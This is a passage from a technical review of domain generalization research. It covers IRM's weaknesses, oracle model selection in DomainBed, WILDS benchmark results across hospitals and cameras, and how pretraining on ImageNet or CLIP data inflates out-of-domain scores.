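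In a modified version of the dataset, shape predicts the label 90% of the time, while colour predicts it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The full version of IRM still ignores colour, but the practical version that people run doesn't.

| Squared loss | ERM | Full IRM | Practical IRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training domain, colour 80% right | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
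| Training domain, colour 75% right | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test domain, colour 10% right | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The reason is a shortcut in the practical objective. Full IRM requires that no function of the model's output could improve the predictions in any domain. The practical version only requires that multiplying the output by a constant couldn't. For squared loss, this means that $\mathbb{E}_d[fY]=\mathbb{E}_d[f^2]$ in every training domain $d$. Let $a$ be the model's output when shape and colour both point to $+1$, and $b$ its output when shape points to $+1$ and colour to $-1$, with the signs flipped for the opposite images. Subtracting the condition for one domain from the condition for the other leaves

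$$(a-b)\Big(\frac{1}{1-2\alpha}-a-b\Big)=0,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of labels that shape gets wrong. One solution is $a=b$, a model that ignores colour. The other is $a+b=1/(1-2\alpha)$. On the original Colored MNIST, $\alpha=0.25$ and the sum would have to be 2, but no such pair of real numbers also satisfies the condition within each domain. With $\alpha=0.1$ the sum is 1.25, and $a\approx0.956$, $b\approx0.294$ satisfies everything. This model uses colour and has a lower training loss than the one that ignores it, so IRM picks it. More training domains don't help, because both sides of the condition are linear in colour's error rate, and a model that satisfies it in two domains satisfies it in all of them.

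The shortcut happens to be harmless in the original Colored MNIST. In the second case the damage is limited, because all the models still give the same yes-or-no answers, which follow shape, and differ only in confidence. A benchmark that reports only accuracy wouldn't show the failure.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyze how many training domains IRM needs. In their model, the label determines some features in the same way in every domain and other "environmental" features in a way that varies by domain. If the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the right predictor only when there are more training domains than environmental features. Otherwise, some combination of environmental features generally has the same best classifier in every training domain, even though the features themselves are distributed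 differently. That combination satisfies IRM's invariance constraint, and using it lowers the training error.

Colored MNIST has two training domains and only one environmental feature, colour, so by this count it is an easy case. PACS has three training domains, but a photograph and a sketch surely differ in more than three ways.

The result is worse if the mixture is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the ideal one on almost all the training data and behaves like ERM everywhere else. IRM's penalty on it is tiny when there are many environmental features. On a test domain far enough from the training domains, it makes the same predictions as ERM, and it is wrong almost every time if the correlations reverse. Their proof doesn't show that training would find this predictor, and some training runs on Colored MNIST clearly found a better one.

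In the original paper, Arjovsky and colleagues asked whether predictors that aren't invariant could pass their penalty, and left the question open. They also reported that they had been unable to extend their guarantee to nonlinear models, but that two domains were often enough in their experiments. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction by Rosenfeld and colleagues relies on domains that barely overlap, and cite a related argument by Ahuja and colleagues that IRM can beat ERM only when the domains overlap substantially. The Colored MNIST domains do overlap substantially, since each contains red and green versions of every digit.

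Experiments on variants of the dataset are less encouraging. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original IRM code to a version with two colours per label, divided into domains in two ways. IRM did no better than ERM in either case, while a network trained on grey images worked perfectly. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compared two ways of optimizing IRM on two variants. With one, IRM's loss was 0.69 on both training and test data, which is the loss of a perfectly invariant but useless model that always answers 50–50. The other lowered the test loss to 0.47 on one variant, against 0.73 for ERM, but left it at 0.69 on the other variant.

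### Two readings of the 65%

One reading of DomainBed's results is that IRM's gain on Colored MNIST is real, but the usual selection rules can't pick out the models that achieve it. Oracle selection gave ERM the same access to test labels, and ERM still reached only 30.0% on the 10% domain, so test labels alone don't explain IRM's 65.2%. Kamath and colleagues also calculated that, with these percentages, IRM's objective leads to the shape classifier without any data from the test domain.

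The gain may instead have come from seeing the test domain. When runs were selected without test labels, IRM scored 10.1% and ERM 10.0%. Oracle selection of the best of 20 runs conveys at most $\log_2 20\approx4.3$ bits, but the researcher needs only one bit to know whether colour will reverse. If colour had matched the label 95% of the time in the hidden domain, the same oracle would have picked a run that relies on colour, and IRM would have had no advantage.

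Both readings are partly right. IRM's penalty adds a good candidate model to the pool, and selecting with test labels finds it. But domain generalization is meant for cases without those labels, where the measured gain is 0.1 points. The original 66.9% doesn't settle the question, because the paper gives no selection rule for it.

The gain also shows little sign of extending beyond Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested, IRM averaged 1.8 points lower than ERM, even with oracle selection. They note that in those datasets the domain changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to the labels, so IRM has no reversal to protect against.

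## WILDS: tests on unseen hospitals, cameras and users

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test than cartoons or coloured digits. The WILDS benchmark contains such a test and nine others. Koh and colleagues chose the datasets with experts in each field, and the domains are ones that arise when such models are used in practice, such as a newly installed camera or a new customer.

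The last two columns of this table give the scores of plain training (ERM).

| Dataset | Task | Domains | New at test | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iWildCam | name the animal in a photo | 323 wildlife cameras | cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | detect tumour in a tissue patch | 5 hospitals | hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | identify the genetic treatment that cells received | 51 laboratory batches | batches | 39.8 | 29.9 |
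| OGB-MolPCBA | predict a molecule's biological activity | 120,084 molecular scaffolds | scaffolds | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | mark the wheat heads in a field photo | 47 imaging sessions | countries | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | flag toxic online comments | 8 demographic identities | nothing | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | classify land use in satellite images | 16 years, 5 world regions | years | 48.6 | 32.3 |
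| PovertyMap | estimate wealth from satellite images | 23 countries, urban and rural | countries | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | predict the stars from a review's text | thousands of reviewers | reviewers | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | complete Python code | 8,421 code repositories | repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The rows aren't comparable because the datasets use different metrics. Camelyon17 and RxRx1 use ordinary accuracy, and PovertyMap uses a correlation. FMoW uses accuracy in the region where the model is least accurate. Amazon uses the accuracy that the model reaches or exceeds for nine out of ten reviewers.

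### Only shifts that hurt plain training

To enter the benchmark, a dataset had to represent a realistic use. It also had to be solvable in principle, so every training set covers several domains and records each example's domain. The shift between training and test data also had to cause a large drop in the score of a model trained with standard methods. Several well-known datasets that Koh and colleagues examined failed this last criterion.

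The WILDS paper also examined BDD100K, a collection of driving videos. Networks trained to recognize which kinds of object appear in an image showed no substantial drop in performance across drivers, weather, times of day or locations. Other researchers had found drops on the same data in harder tasks, such as outlining each object. Drops were mostly modest on Yelp reviews split by user or time, and on the Amazon reviews when split by time or product category.

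Koh and colleagues also tested models on records of police stops in New York. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one, and accuracy differed widely between racial groups and locations. But the differences didn't shrink when they trained models specifically on the groups with the worst results. They concluded that the cause was noisier data for those groups, possibly due to biased policing, rather than distribution shift. A dataset on where proteins bind to DNA in different cell types did show a gap from distribution shift, but they left it out of WILDS because no model could fit all the cell types, even when trained on all of them.

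Koh and colleagues selected the drops in the table for being large, so the table doesn't show how often a change of domain causes trouble. Selecting large drops makes sense for a benchmark of methods, because a method can't recover accuracy that wasn't lost under plain training. Similarly, a countermeasure can't reduce an exploit that an untreated model never uses.

The size of a drop also depends on what counts as in-distribution. On Camelyon17, accuracy is 22.9 points lower on the fifth hospital than on the training hospitals, but the gap is 11.9 points when the comparison is a model trained with one of the fifth hospital's slides. Koh and colleagues think the smaller number is an underestimate, because a single slide is very little local data. On RxRx1, the same kind of comparison widens the gap. In-distribution accuracy is 35.9% on images from the training batches, while a model trained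 partly on the test batches reaches 39.8% on them. The training batches contain slightly more of a rare cell type that is hard to classify, so using them as the baseline understates the gap.

### Five hospitals and 323 cameras

On Camelyon17, ERM's accuracy is 93.2% on the three training hospitals, 84.9% on the validation hospital and 70.3% on the test hospital. The validation score is somewhat inflated because Koh and colleagues stopped each training run when accuracy at that hospital was highest. A researcher who had tested only on the validation hospital would have reported a drop of about 8 points instead of 23.

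iWildCam has many more domains. Its 203,029 photos come from motion-triggered cameras in several countries, and Koh and colleagues divided the cameras at random. The training set has 129,809 photos from 243 cameras, the validation set 14,961 photos from 32 others, and the test set 42,791 photos from the remaining 48. Two smaller sets contain photos that the training cameras took on other days, and they measure in-distribution performance. Because the cameras were divided at random, the test cameras should be about as difficult as the training cameras, so Koh and colleagues didn't consider a mixed training set necessary here.

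The metric is macro F1. A species' F1 score combines the share of its photos that the model finds with the share of the model's identifications of it that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores over species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. ERM scores 47.0 on the training cameras and 31.0 on the new ones. Its accuracy falls much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%. About a third of the photos contain no animal, and a model can get fairly high accuracy by classifying only those and a few common species correctly. Most of the decline in performance is on rare species, which are often the ones ecologists care most about.

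*Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) found that half of the cameras show fewer than five species, out of 182 possible labels. A network can therefore learn to associate a particular clearing with a particular kind of deer, which helps on photos from the same camera and hurts on photos from a new one. Methods that try to make the features similar at every camera also have trouble, because the animals differ from camera to camera.

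### Plain training against three rivals

Koh and colleagues ran CORAL, IRM and Group DRO on the datasets, treating each camera, hospital or batch as a domain. These are the out-of-distribution scores, with the standard deviation across repeated runs in parentheses.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | CORAL | IRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iWildCam | 31.0 (1.3) | 23.9 (2.1) | 32.8 (0.1) | 15.1 (4.9) |
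| Camelyon17 | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | 59.5 (7.7) | 64.2 (8.1) |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 (0.4) | 23.0 (0.3) | 28.4 (0.3) | 8.2 (1.1) |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 (0.3) | 22.4 (0.6) | 17.9 (0.5) | 15.6 (0.3) |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 (1.8) | 47.9 (2.0) | – | – |
| CivilComments | 56.0 (3.6) | 70.0 (2.0) | 65.6 (1.3) | 66.3 (2.1) |
| FMoW | 32.3 (1.3) | 30.8 (0.8) | 31.7 (1.2) | 30.0 (1.4) |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.06) | 0.44 (0.06) | 0.43 (0.07) |
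| Amazon | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | 52.9 (0.8) | 52.4 (0.8) |
| Py150 | 67.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) | 64.3 (0.2) |

(ERM's wheat score differs from the one in the first table because the in-distribution comparison there needed a slightly different test set.)

Outside CivilComments, only CORAL on iWildCam scores above ERM, by 1.8 points over three runs. The remaining scores match ERM's or fall below it, some by far more than any gap in DomainBed's averages, where most methods stayed within a point or two of ERM. The largest loss is on RxRx1, where IRM scores 8.2%.

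That number is weak evidence about unseen batches in particular. Even on new images from the *training* batches, IRM got only 9.9%, against 35.9% for ERM, so it had hardly learned the task. On iWildCam, Koh and colleagues suspect that the usual way of estimating IRM's penalty goes wrong when a domain has few examples. Small domains may also explain part of the losses on OGB-MolPCBA, where a training scaffold (a group of molecules with the same skeleton) contains 7.8 molecules on average, which isn't many for estimating the distribution of its features.

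Tuning is another possible explanation. Koh and colleagues generally chose the learning rate and similar settings for ERM and reused them for the other methods. They then searched separately over the penalty weight, trying three values for CORAL and four for IRM, and left Group DRO at a default step size. DomainBed, by contrast, ran a full search for every method. On Camelyon17, the best weight tried was the smallest one for both CORAL and IRM, which suggests that an even smaller weight might have done better. The table is therefore good evidence that these methods don't work off the shelf, but weaker evidence about how they would perform if tuned as carefully as ERM.

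The spread between runs matters most on Camelyon17, where Koh and colleagues ran ten random seeds instead of the usual three. The standard deviations are 6 to 8 points, so Group DRO's deficit of 1.9 points is too small to distinguish from chance. CORAL's deficit of 10.8 points is about three times its standard error and is probably real. Three runs of a new method could easily show an improvement of several points by luck, so Koh and colleagues ask for ten seeds in any Camelyon17 leaderboard entry.

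Accuracy on RxRx1 can depend heavily on the rules of the test. ERM gets 29.9%, but the best entrants in an earlier public competition got nearly perfect accuracy on the same test batches. They had larger networks, more detailed images, and labels for some control samples in the test batches. They also exploited the layout of the experiment. Each treatment appears only once per batch, so a confident answer for one sample rules out that answer for the others. Koh and colleagues withheld the control labels and advise against using the layout, because doing so doesn't make a model better at recognizing cells.

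### Why reweighting helped on CivilComments

CivilComments is a pure subpopulation shift. The test comments mention the same eight identities as the training comments, including female, Muslim, Black and LGBTQ. For each identity, the benchmark measures accuracy on toxic and harmless comments separately, and the score is the lowest of these accuracies. A classifier can learn from biased training data to associate an identity with toxicity and then flag harmless comments that mention it. Such comments are a small share of the total, so errors on them add little to the average loss that ERM minimizes. ERM's accuracy is 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst group.

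Every group occurs in the training data, so Group DRO can concentrate on the worst one. It reaches 70.0%, a solid gain but still 22 points short of ERM's average. CORAL and IRM also improve on ERM, by about ten points, but Koh and colleagues don't credit the methods' penalties, because their code for both happened to sample the minority groups more often.

A later result suggests that even simpler reweighting achieves most of Group DRO's gain. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) reports 66.6% accuracy on the worst group for ERM trained with toxic and harmless comments balanced, without using any information about the identities. If the two sets of runs are comparable, balancing alone accounts for about ten of the fourteen points that Group DRO gained.

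Group DRO did slightly worse than ERM on FMoW, even though FMoW is also scored on its worst region and all five world regions occur in its training data. Koh and colleagues note that the differences between regions appear only when the model classifies images from later years. If so, the training data contain no obviously weak region for a method to favour.

### Validation on seen or unseen domains

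In DomainBed, ERM did better at test with training-domain validation than with leave-one-domain-out validation. Koh and colleagues instead used a validation set from domains in neither the training nor the test set for all their baseline results.

The WILDS paper compared the two kinds of validation set for ERM on six datasets. Validation on unseen domains raised the test score from 65.8 to 70.3 on Camelyon17, from 29.8 to 31.0 on iWildCam and from 31.9 to 32.8 on FMoW. It made no difference on PovertyMap, Amazon and Py150. Only the Camelyon17 gain is sizeable, and it could be partly luck, given the variation between seeds on that dataset. In-distribution accuracy on Camelyon17 also fell, from 98.7% to 93.2%.

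Koh and colleagues suggest that the disagreement arises because most WILDS datasets have many domains, while DomainBed's have a few that differ greatly, such as cartoons and photographs. A score on 32 unseen cameras is a reasonable forecast of the score on 48 others, but a score on cartoons may be a poor guide to the score on sketches. The number of domains can't be the whole explanation, though, since the largest gain was on Camelyon17, which has only five hospitals. Similarity may matter more there, as slides from two hospitals differ mainly in colour.

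They also mention differences in procedure, one of which seems important. Leave-one-domain-out validation scores networks trained on one domain fewer than the final network, while WILDS never trains on its validation domains, so the network it validates is the same one it tests.

Irie and colleagues were less satisfied with validation on unseen cameras. From the same iWildCam training runs, they picked one checkpoint (a saved state of the network) by validation accuracy and another by validation F1. The first was more accurate on the validation cameras, 66.6% against 64.1%, but slightly less accurate on the test cameras, 68.6% against 69.0%. A researcher could not have relied on validation accuracy to choose between two methods. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because the validation cameras differ from the test cameras much as the training cameras do.

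They also found that the FMoW baseline was poorly tuned. Reducing the batch size from 64 to 20 raised worst-region test accuracy from 31.4% to 34.4%, and adding a higher learning rate and more frequent checkpoints raised it to 34.8%. Fish, a domain generalization method that matches gradients across domains, had a reported accuracy of 34.6%, so ordinary tuning was enough to erase its 2.3-point lead over the official baseline.

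### Adding unlabelled data

In a 2022 ICLR paper, Sagawa and colleagues extended WILDS by adding 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of its ten datasets, without changing the labelled data or the metrics. Hospitals and satellites produce images faster than experts can label them, so a developer could realistically have some unlabelled data. For most datasets the unlabelled examples come from the test domains, so training on them is domain adaptation, an easier problem than domain generalization.

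Sagawa and colleagues tested methods that align features between domains (CORAL and DANN) and methods that train a network on its own predictions for the unlabelled data (Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student). They also tried pretraining on the unlabelled data, using SwAV for images. ERM used no unlabelled data. These are the out-of-distribution results on the three image classification datasets.

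| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW | iWildCam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM without augmentation | 70.8 (7.2) | 33.7 (1.5) | 30.6 (1.1) |
| ERM | 82.0 (7.4) | 34.8 (1.5) | 32.2 (1.2) |
| CORAL | 77.9 (6.6) | 34.1 (0.6) | 27.9 (0.4) |
| DANN | 68.4 (9.2) | 34.6 (1.7) | 31.9 (1.4) |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 (8.2) | 33.7 (0.2) | 30.3 (0.4) |
| FixMatch | 71.0 (4.9) | 32.1 (2.0) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 (1.7) | 37.8 (0.6) | 32.1 (0.7) |
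| SwAV | 91.4 (2.0) | 36.3 (1.0) | 29.0 (2.0) |

Noisy Student and SwAV helped on Camelyon17 and FMoW, and on Camelyon17 they also made the results much steadier from run to run. No method clearly beat ERM on any of the other six datasets. The extra images did contain useful information, since ERM reached 58.7% on FMoW and 44.0 on iWildCam when Sagawa and colleagues gave it the images' true labels.

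Augmentation improved results on Camelyon17 by about eleven points without any unlabelled data. It includes random colour changes, which imitate differences in staining between hospitals. Compared with ERM without augmentation, SwAV would seem to gain twenty points, but more than half of that gain would come from the augmentation.

Sagawa and colleagues also ran their code on a standard test from earlier work, in which a network trained on photographs has to recognize sketches. Every method except CORAL beat ERM on that test, so a bug is unlikely to explain the poor results on WILDS. Success on sketches evidently didn't predict success on hospitals or cameras.

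### WILDS in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026 the WILDS home page mentioned no update after the unlabelled data. Researchers still use the datasets, but often with their own splits, networks and metrics, so new results are hard to compare with the original table. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) tests a reweighting method on iWildCam with 64 training cameras instead of 243, and scores it with its own group metric. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) claims the best accuracy on the held-out hospitals of Camelyon17. It uses one small convolutional network for every method, whereas Koh and colleagues used a 121-layer one. The comparison is fair among the methods it includes, but it doesn't show whether the new method would beat the official baseline.

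*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, argues for scoring methods on the whole distribution of errors across test domains, including the worst, instead of on the average error. Its method's worst-case error was less than half of ERM's. Someone who plans to install cameras in hundreds of places may well prefer this measure, which differs from the one on which CORAL and the others fell short in 2020.

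*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reproduced the original gap by retraining the Camelyon17 baseline. It used a copy of the data because WILDS's download server was unreachable, and checked that the split sizes matched. The network was 96.6% accurate on the training hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% on the two held-out ones. The lower score is close to the 65.8% that Koh and colleagues got when they, too, selected models on the training hospitals.

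*PRISM* (2026) measures how well eight large models pretrained on pathology images transfer between the five hospitals, testing all twenty ordered pairs instead of using one fixed test hospital. How well the models' confidence matched their accuracy depended mostly on the test hospital. The official split can't reveal this dependence because it has only one test hospital.

The largest improvement without any pretraining comes from directly correcting the cause, differences in staining colour between hospitals. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) describes a small network trained from scratch on three hospitals and scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random tumour patch above a random healthy one. On a held-out hospital the AUC was 0.754, with a standard deviation of 0.059 over five seeds. Converting every image to a common staining colour, estimated from a single training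 patch, raised the AUC to 0.984 (standard deviation 0.001). Standardizing the colour channels of each image separately worked just as well, at 0.987, while applying a fixed random colour change to all images lowered the AUC to 0.631.

So most of the Camelyon17 gap seems to come from colour differences, and a remedy from long before WILDS nearly closes it. It works because somebody knew what differed between the hospitals, and it would not help with shifts between reviewers or code repositories. Koh and colleagues anticipated this when they planned two leaderboards for Camelyon17, one of which excludes colour-specific techniques and pretrained networks.

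## Pretrained models that have already seen the test domain

When DomainBed holds out the photographs in PACS, it trains a network on paintings, cartoons and sketches and tests it on photographs. But the network was already pretrained on ImageNet, about 1.3 million labelled images that are nearly all photographs, so the held-out domain was absent only from the last stage of training. As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, a developer who starts from a pretrained model also indirectly uses its entire pretraining dataset.

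The overlap affects all five of DomainBed's non-digit datasets, since each has at least one photographic domain.

Yu and five co-authors argue that the overlap can distort comparisons between methods in DomainBed, even though they all start from the same pretrained weights. A method can do well by preserving what the network learned from ImageNet, while learning little from the training domains that applies to a new one. The benchmark would then rank methods by how well they use ImageNet.

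### Training only the last layer

To test how much the scores depend on ImageNet, Yu's team trained an ImageNet-pretrained network with ERM in two ways. Fine-tuning updates every layer, as DomainBed does. Linear probing freezes the network and trains only the final classifier, so all the features come from ImageNet. Fine-tuning uses the training domains far more, so with enough data one would expect it to score higher.

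The table gives test accuracy for seven hidden domains. The last column gives each domain's Fréchet inception distance from ImageNet, which is lower when the two image collections have more similar features.

| Hidden domain | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | Distance from ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office-Home, ordinary photographs | 79.7 | 75.7 | 57 |
| Office-Home, art | 64.0 | 61.1 | 62 |
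| Office-Home, product pictures | 77.7 | 73.9 | 78 |
| Office-Home, clip art | 50.3 | 51.1 | 92 |
| PACS, art paintings | 71.8 | 86.1 | 128 |
| PACS, cartoons | 53.8 | 80.4 | 149 |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 | 210 |

Linear probing averaged 67.9% on Office-Home, compared with 65.5% for fine-tuning. This advantage disappeared as the hidden domain became less like ImageNet, and on sketches linear probing was 31 points less accurate than fine-tuning. DomainNet showed the same pattern. Linear probing was 9 points less accurate on average but more accurate on photographs, at 61.9% to 59.0%. On four domains close to ImageNet, the team also froze one, two or three of the network's four blocks of layers, and accuracy rose with each block frozen.

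Linear probing can outperform fine-tuning even if no test images leaked into pretraining. The team cites a theoretical analysis in which fine-tuning distorts features that were already good enough for the test domain. Whether or not images leaked, the training domains contributed little beyond the class names on these photographic domains, so a high score there is weak evidence of generalizing from cartoons to photographs.

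Linear probing still beat fine-tuning on Office-Home with a smaller network, ResNet-18 (62.3% against 58.5%), and narrowly with a larger one, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 (74.1% against 73.5%). The result reversed with weights from MoCo-v2, where linear probing got 43.4% on Office-Home and fine-tuning got 57.3%. MoCo-v2 is a self-supervised method, meaning that it trains on the ImageNet pictures without their labels, in this case by learning to match two altered copies of the same picture. Results on the other datasets were similar, though the paper's figures for the wildlife cameras duplicate its VLCS figures, apparently by mistake.

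Yu's team concludes that self-supervised weights leak less because they carry no label information. That is plausible, but the test alone can't establish it. With SimCLR-v2, another self-supervised method, linear probing reached only 7.5% and fine-tuning 53.8%. If a linear classifier can barely use a network's features, linear probing would lose to fine-tuning on almost any domain, whether or not that domain had leaked. The MoCo-v2 network was also pretrained on the same photographs as the supervised one.

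### How the ranking changed

Yu's team then reran ten methods, starting from self-supervised weights. They dropped the digit and wildlife camera datasets and added NICO++, a set of 88,866 photographs grouped by setting, such as grass, water or dim light. They averaged the results over five datasets.

| Method | Supervised ResNet-50 (old protocol) | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3 ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
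| SWAD | 72.9 | 69.0 | 73.8 |
| CORAL | 70.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| Fishr | 70.2 | 65.4 | 71.8 |
| SagNet | 70.2 | 65.2 | 71.2 |
| Mixup | 69.6 | 66.3 | 71.9 |
| ERM | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| RSC | 69.0 | 67.9 | 72.0 |
| Group DRO | 67.6 | 64.9 | 71.3 |
| IRM | 67.5 | 65.5 | 71.6 |
| MMD | 65.8 | 65.9 | 67.0 |

SWAD, which averages the network's weights over a stretch of training, came first each time. RSC rose from seventh to second on both new leaderboards. Fishr, which makes the variance of the gradients similar across domains, fell from third to eighth with MoCo-v2 and to sixth with MoCo-v3. SagNet fell from fourth to ninth on both.

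Some of these moves mean very little, since second and sixth place are only 0.2 points apart with MoCo-v3. Besides changing the pretraining, the new protocol tests each DomainNet and NICO++ model on two domains at once, draws 10 hyperparameter combinations instead of 20, and uses a different range for one of MMD's hyperparameters because MMD's training loss wouldn't fall otherwise. MMD's score on DomainNet rose from 23.4% to 39.3%, probably more because of the new range than because of MoCo-v2.

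As a check, the team trained ResNet-50 from scratch on DomainNet and NICO++, the only two datasets large enough, and compared the rankings of the ten methods with those from pretrained models. The rank correlation was 0.26 for supervised pretraining, 0.58 for MoCo-v2 and 0.60 for MoCo-v3. With ten methods, a rank correlation below about 0.65 isn't significant at the 5% level, so these figures are suggestive at best.

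CORAL's result without pretraining is more informative because CORAL had the highest average in DomainBed. Trained from scratch, it scored 31.3% on DomainNet against 33.3% for ERM, and 48.9% on NICO++ against 49.1%. Any small advantage CORAL has seems to depend on starting from good features. SWAD kept a lead of 4 to 6 points over ERM from scratch. Yu's team says SWAD also ranks first without pretraining, although Mixup beat it on NICO++ by 58.8% to 55.3%.

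### Scoring one model on several test domains

Information about the test domain can reach a model through pretraining or through hyperparameters chosen with test labels, the oracle selection that DomainBed reports separately. DomainBed's rules don't fully prevent the use of test labels, because a researcher who has seen test results can narrow the search range beforehand and then follow the official procedure. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* goes further and calls benchmarking domain generalization "contradictory", since researchers repeatedly evaluate on the same target domains.

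DomainBed also tunes hyperparameters separately for each hidden domain, which someone deploying a single model to many unknown places can't do. Yu's team therefore proposed testing each trained model on several domains and requiring the same hyperparameters for all of them.

Let $a_k(h)$ be the accuracy on test domain $k$ with hyperparameters $h$. For $K$ test domains,

$$\max_h \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k(h)\;\le\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_h a_k(h).$$

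The left side is the best result oracle selection can achieve with one choice shared across domains, and the right side is its result when it chooses separately for each domain. Sharing the choice can therefore never increase the oracle's advantage, but how much it reduces the advantage has to be measured.

To measure it, the team split DomainNet's six domains into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other, then swapped the groups. They did the same with NICO++. The table gives the oracle's advantage over training-domain validation, in percentage points.

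| Test domains | Chosen separately | Shared by two | Shared by three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The cut ranges from 35% to 79%. What remains can still matter, since 0.72 points would move a method several places on the leaderboards above. Using more test domains also leaves fewer for training. In this experiment, each model trained on three domains instead of five. PACS, VLCS and Office-Home have only four domains each, so the team kept a single test domain for those datasets.

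### Images that CLIP had already learned

By 2024 the strongest domain generalization methods started from CLIP instead of a model pretrained on ImageNet. CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings. It was trained on hundreds of millions of web images with their captions to make the embeddings of an image and its own caption similar. It can classify a picture without further training by comparing the picture's embedding with the embeddings of "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a horse" and so on.

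In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied what the newer methods add to CLIP. Before any fine-tuning, they scored every image in DomainBed's five non-digit datasets by the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and that of its correct label. They used a copy of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, both for scoring and as the starting point for every method.

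They discarded images scoring below 0.15, because many turned out to be mislabeled when checked by hand, and images scoring above 0.4, because these often had the label written in the picture. They then split the rest at 0.21 into an aligned set, which CLIP had learned well, and a misaligned set. They trained the methods on the full datasets as usual and changed only the evaluation.

| Model | Aligned | Misaligned | All images |
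| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP without further training | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| MPA | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Reference trained on all domains | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

MPA averages the network's weights during training, MIRO penalizes features that drift from the pretrained ones, and CLIPood keeps both weights and outputs close to the original CLIP. The reference model is trained on 80% of the images from every domain, including the test domain, and tested on the rest.

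Plain fine-tuning (ERM) scored 6 points below CLIP without further training over all images, so part of a new method's lead over ERM comes from avoiding that damage. CLIPood, the newest method, leads ERM by 12.6 points but CLIP by only 6.6. On the misaligned images, it only matched the older combination of MIRO and MPA.

The results of Teterwak and colleagues support a milder claim than their conclusion that current methods mainly exploit pretraining and learn few new features that generalize. The wildlife camera dataset distorts the averages because every method scores far below the reference on it (CLIPood got 19.9% on the misaligned images, against 83.2%). On the other four datasets, CLIPood beat CLIP without fine-tuning by about 0.5 points on aligned images and about 7 on misaligned ones. Fine-tuning therefore taught the network something where CLIP was weak, though CLIPood was still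 about 8 points short of the reference. Where CLIP was strong, there was almost no room to improve, and on the aligned images of PACS, CLIPood corrected 70 of CLIP's mistakes but introduced 179 new ones.

The split has weaknesses. The researchers chose the 0.21 cutoff because accuracy begins to climb there in their plot for one of the methods they later tested, which guarantees some gap between the two sets. Misaligned images are also harder for reasons unrelated to domains. The labelled object tends to be smaller, and between 11% and 23% of the labels in the 0.15–0.20 band are wrong for Office-Home, DomainNet and the wildlife cameras. Even the reference model, which trains on the test domain, drops 15 points from aligned to misaligned images, compared with about 28 for CLIPood.

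You also can't tell from low alignment what was in the pretraining data. Teterwak and colleagues found exact duplicates of some test images in LAION-400M, but a test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour there predicted accuracy much less well than alignment did. When they split PACS by that similarity, accuracy was 97.2% on one part and 95.6% on the other. Testing whether CLIP's accuracy on drawings comes from having seen drawings required removing them from the pretraining data.

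### Removing the drawings from CLIP's training data

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) did that in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had removed near-duplicates of test images from CLIP's training data and found that the model still did well on sketches. But removing copies of particular sketches left other sketches in place, and at least 6.4% of the pruned dataset was still what the team calls renditions, meaning drawings, paintings, clip art and other pictures with simplified textures.

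For the new study, they labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous and trained classifiers on most of them. They set the classifiers to about 98% precision, which meant discarding most images. From a deduplicated set of 200 million LAION images, they extracted LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test sets in the same way because these also mixed domains. For example, about a tenth of a sample from DomainNet's painting domain were natural images.

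They then trained CLIP from scratch on different datasets of 57 million images each and tested it on the cleaned test sets.

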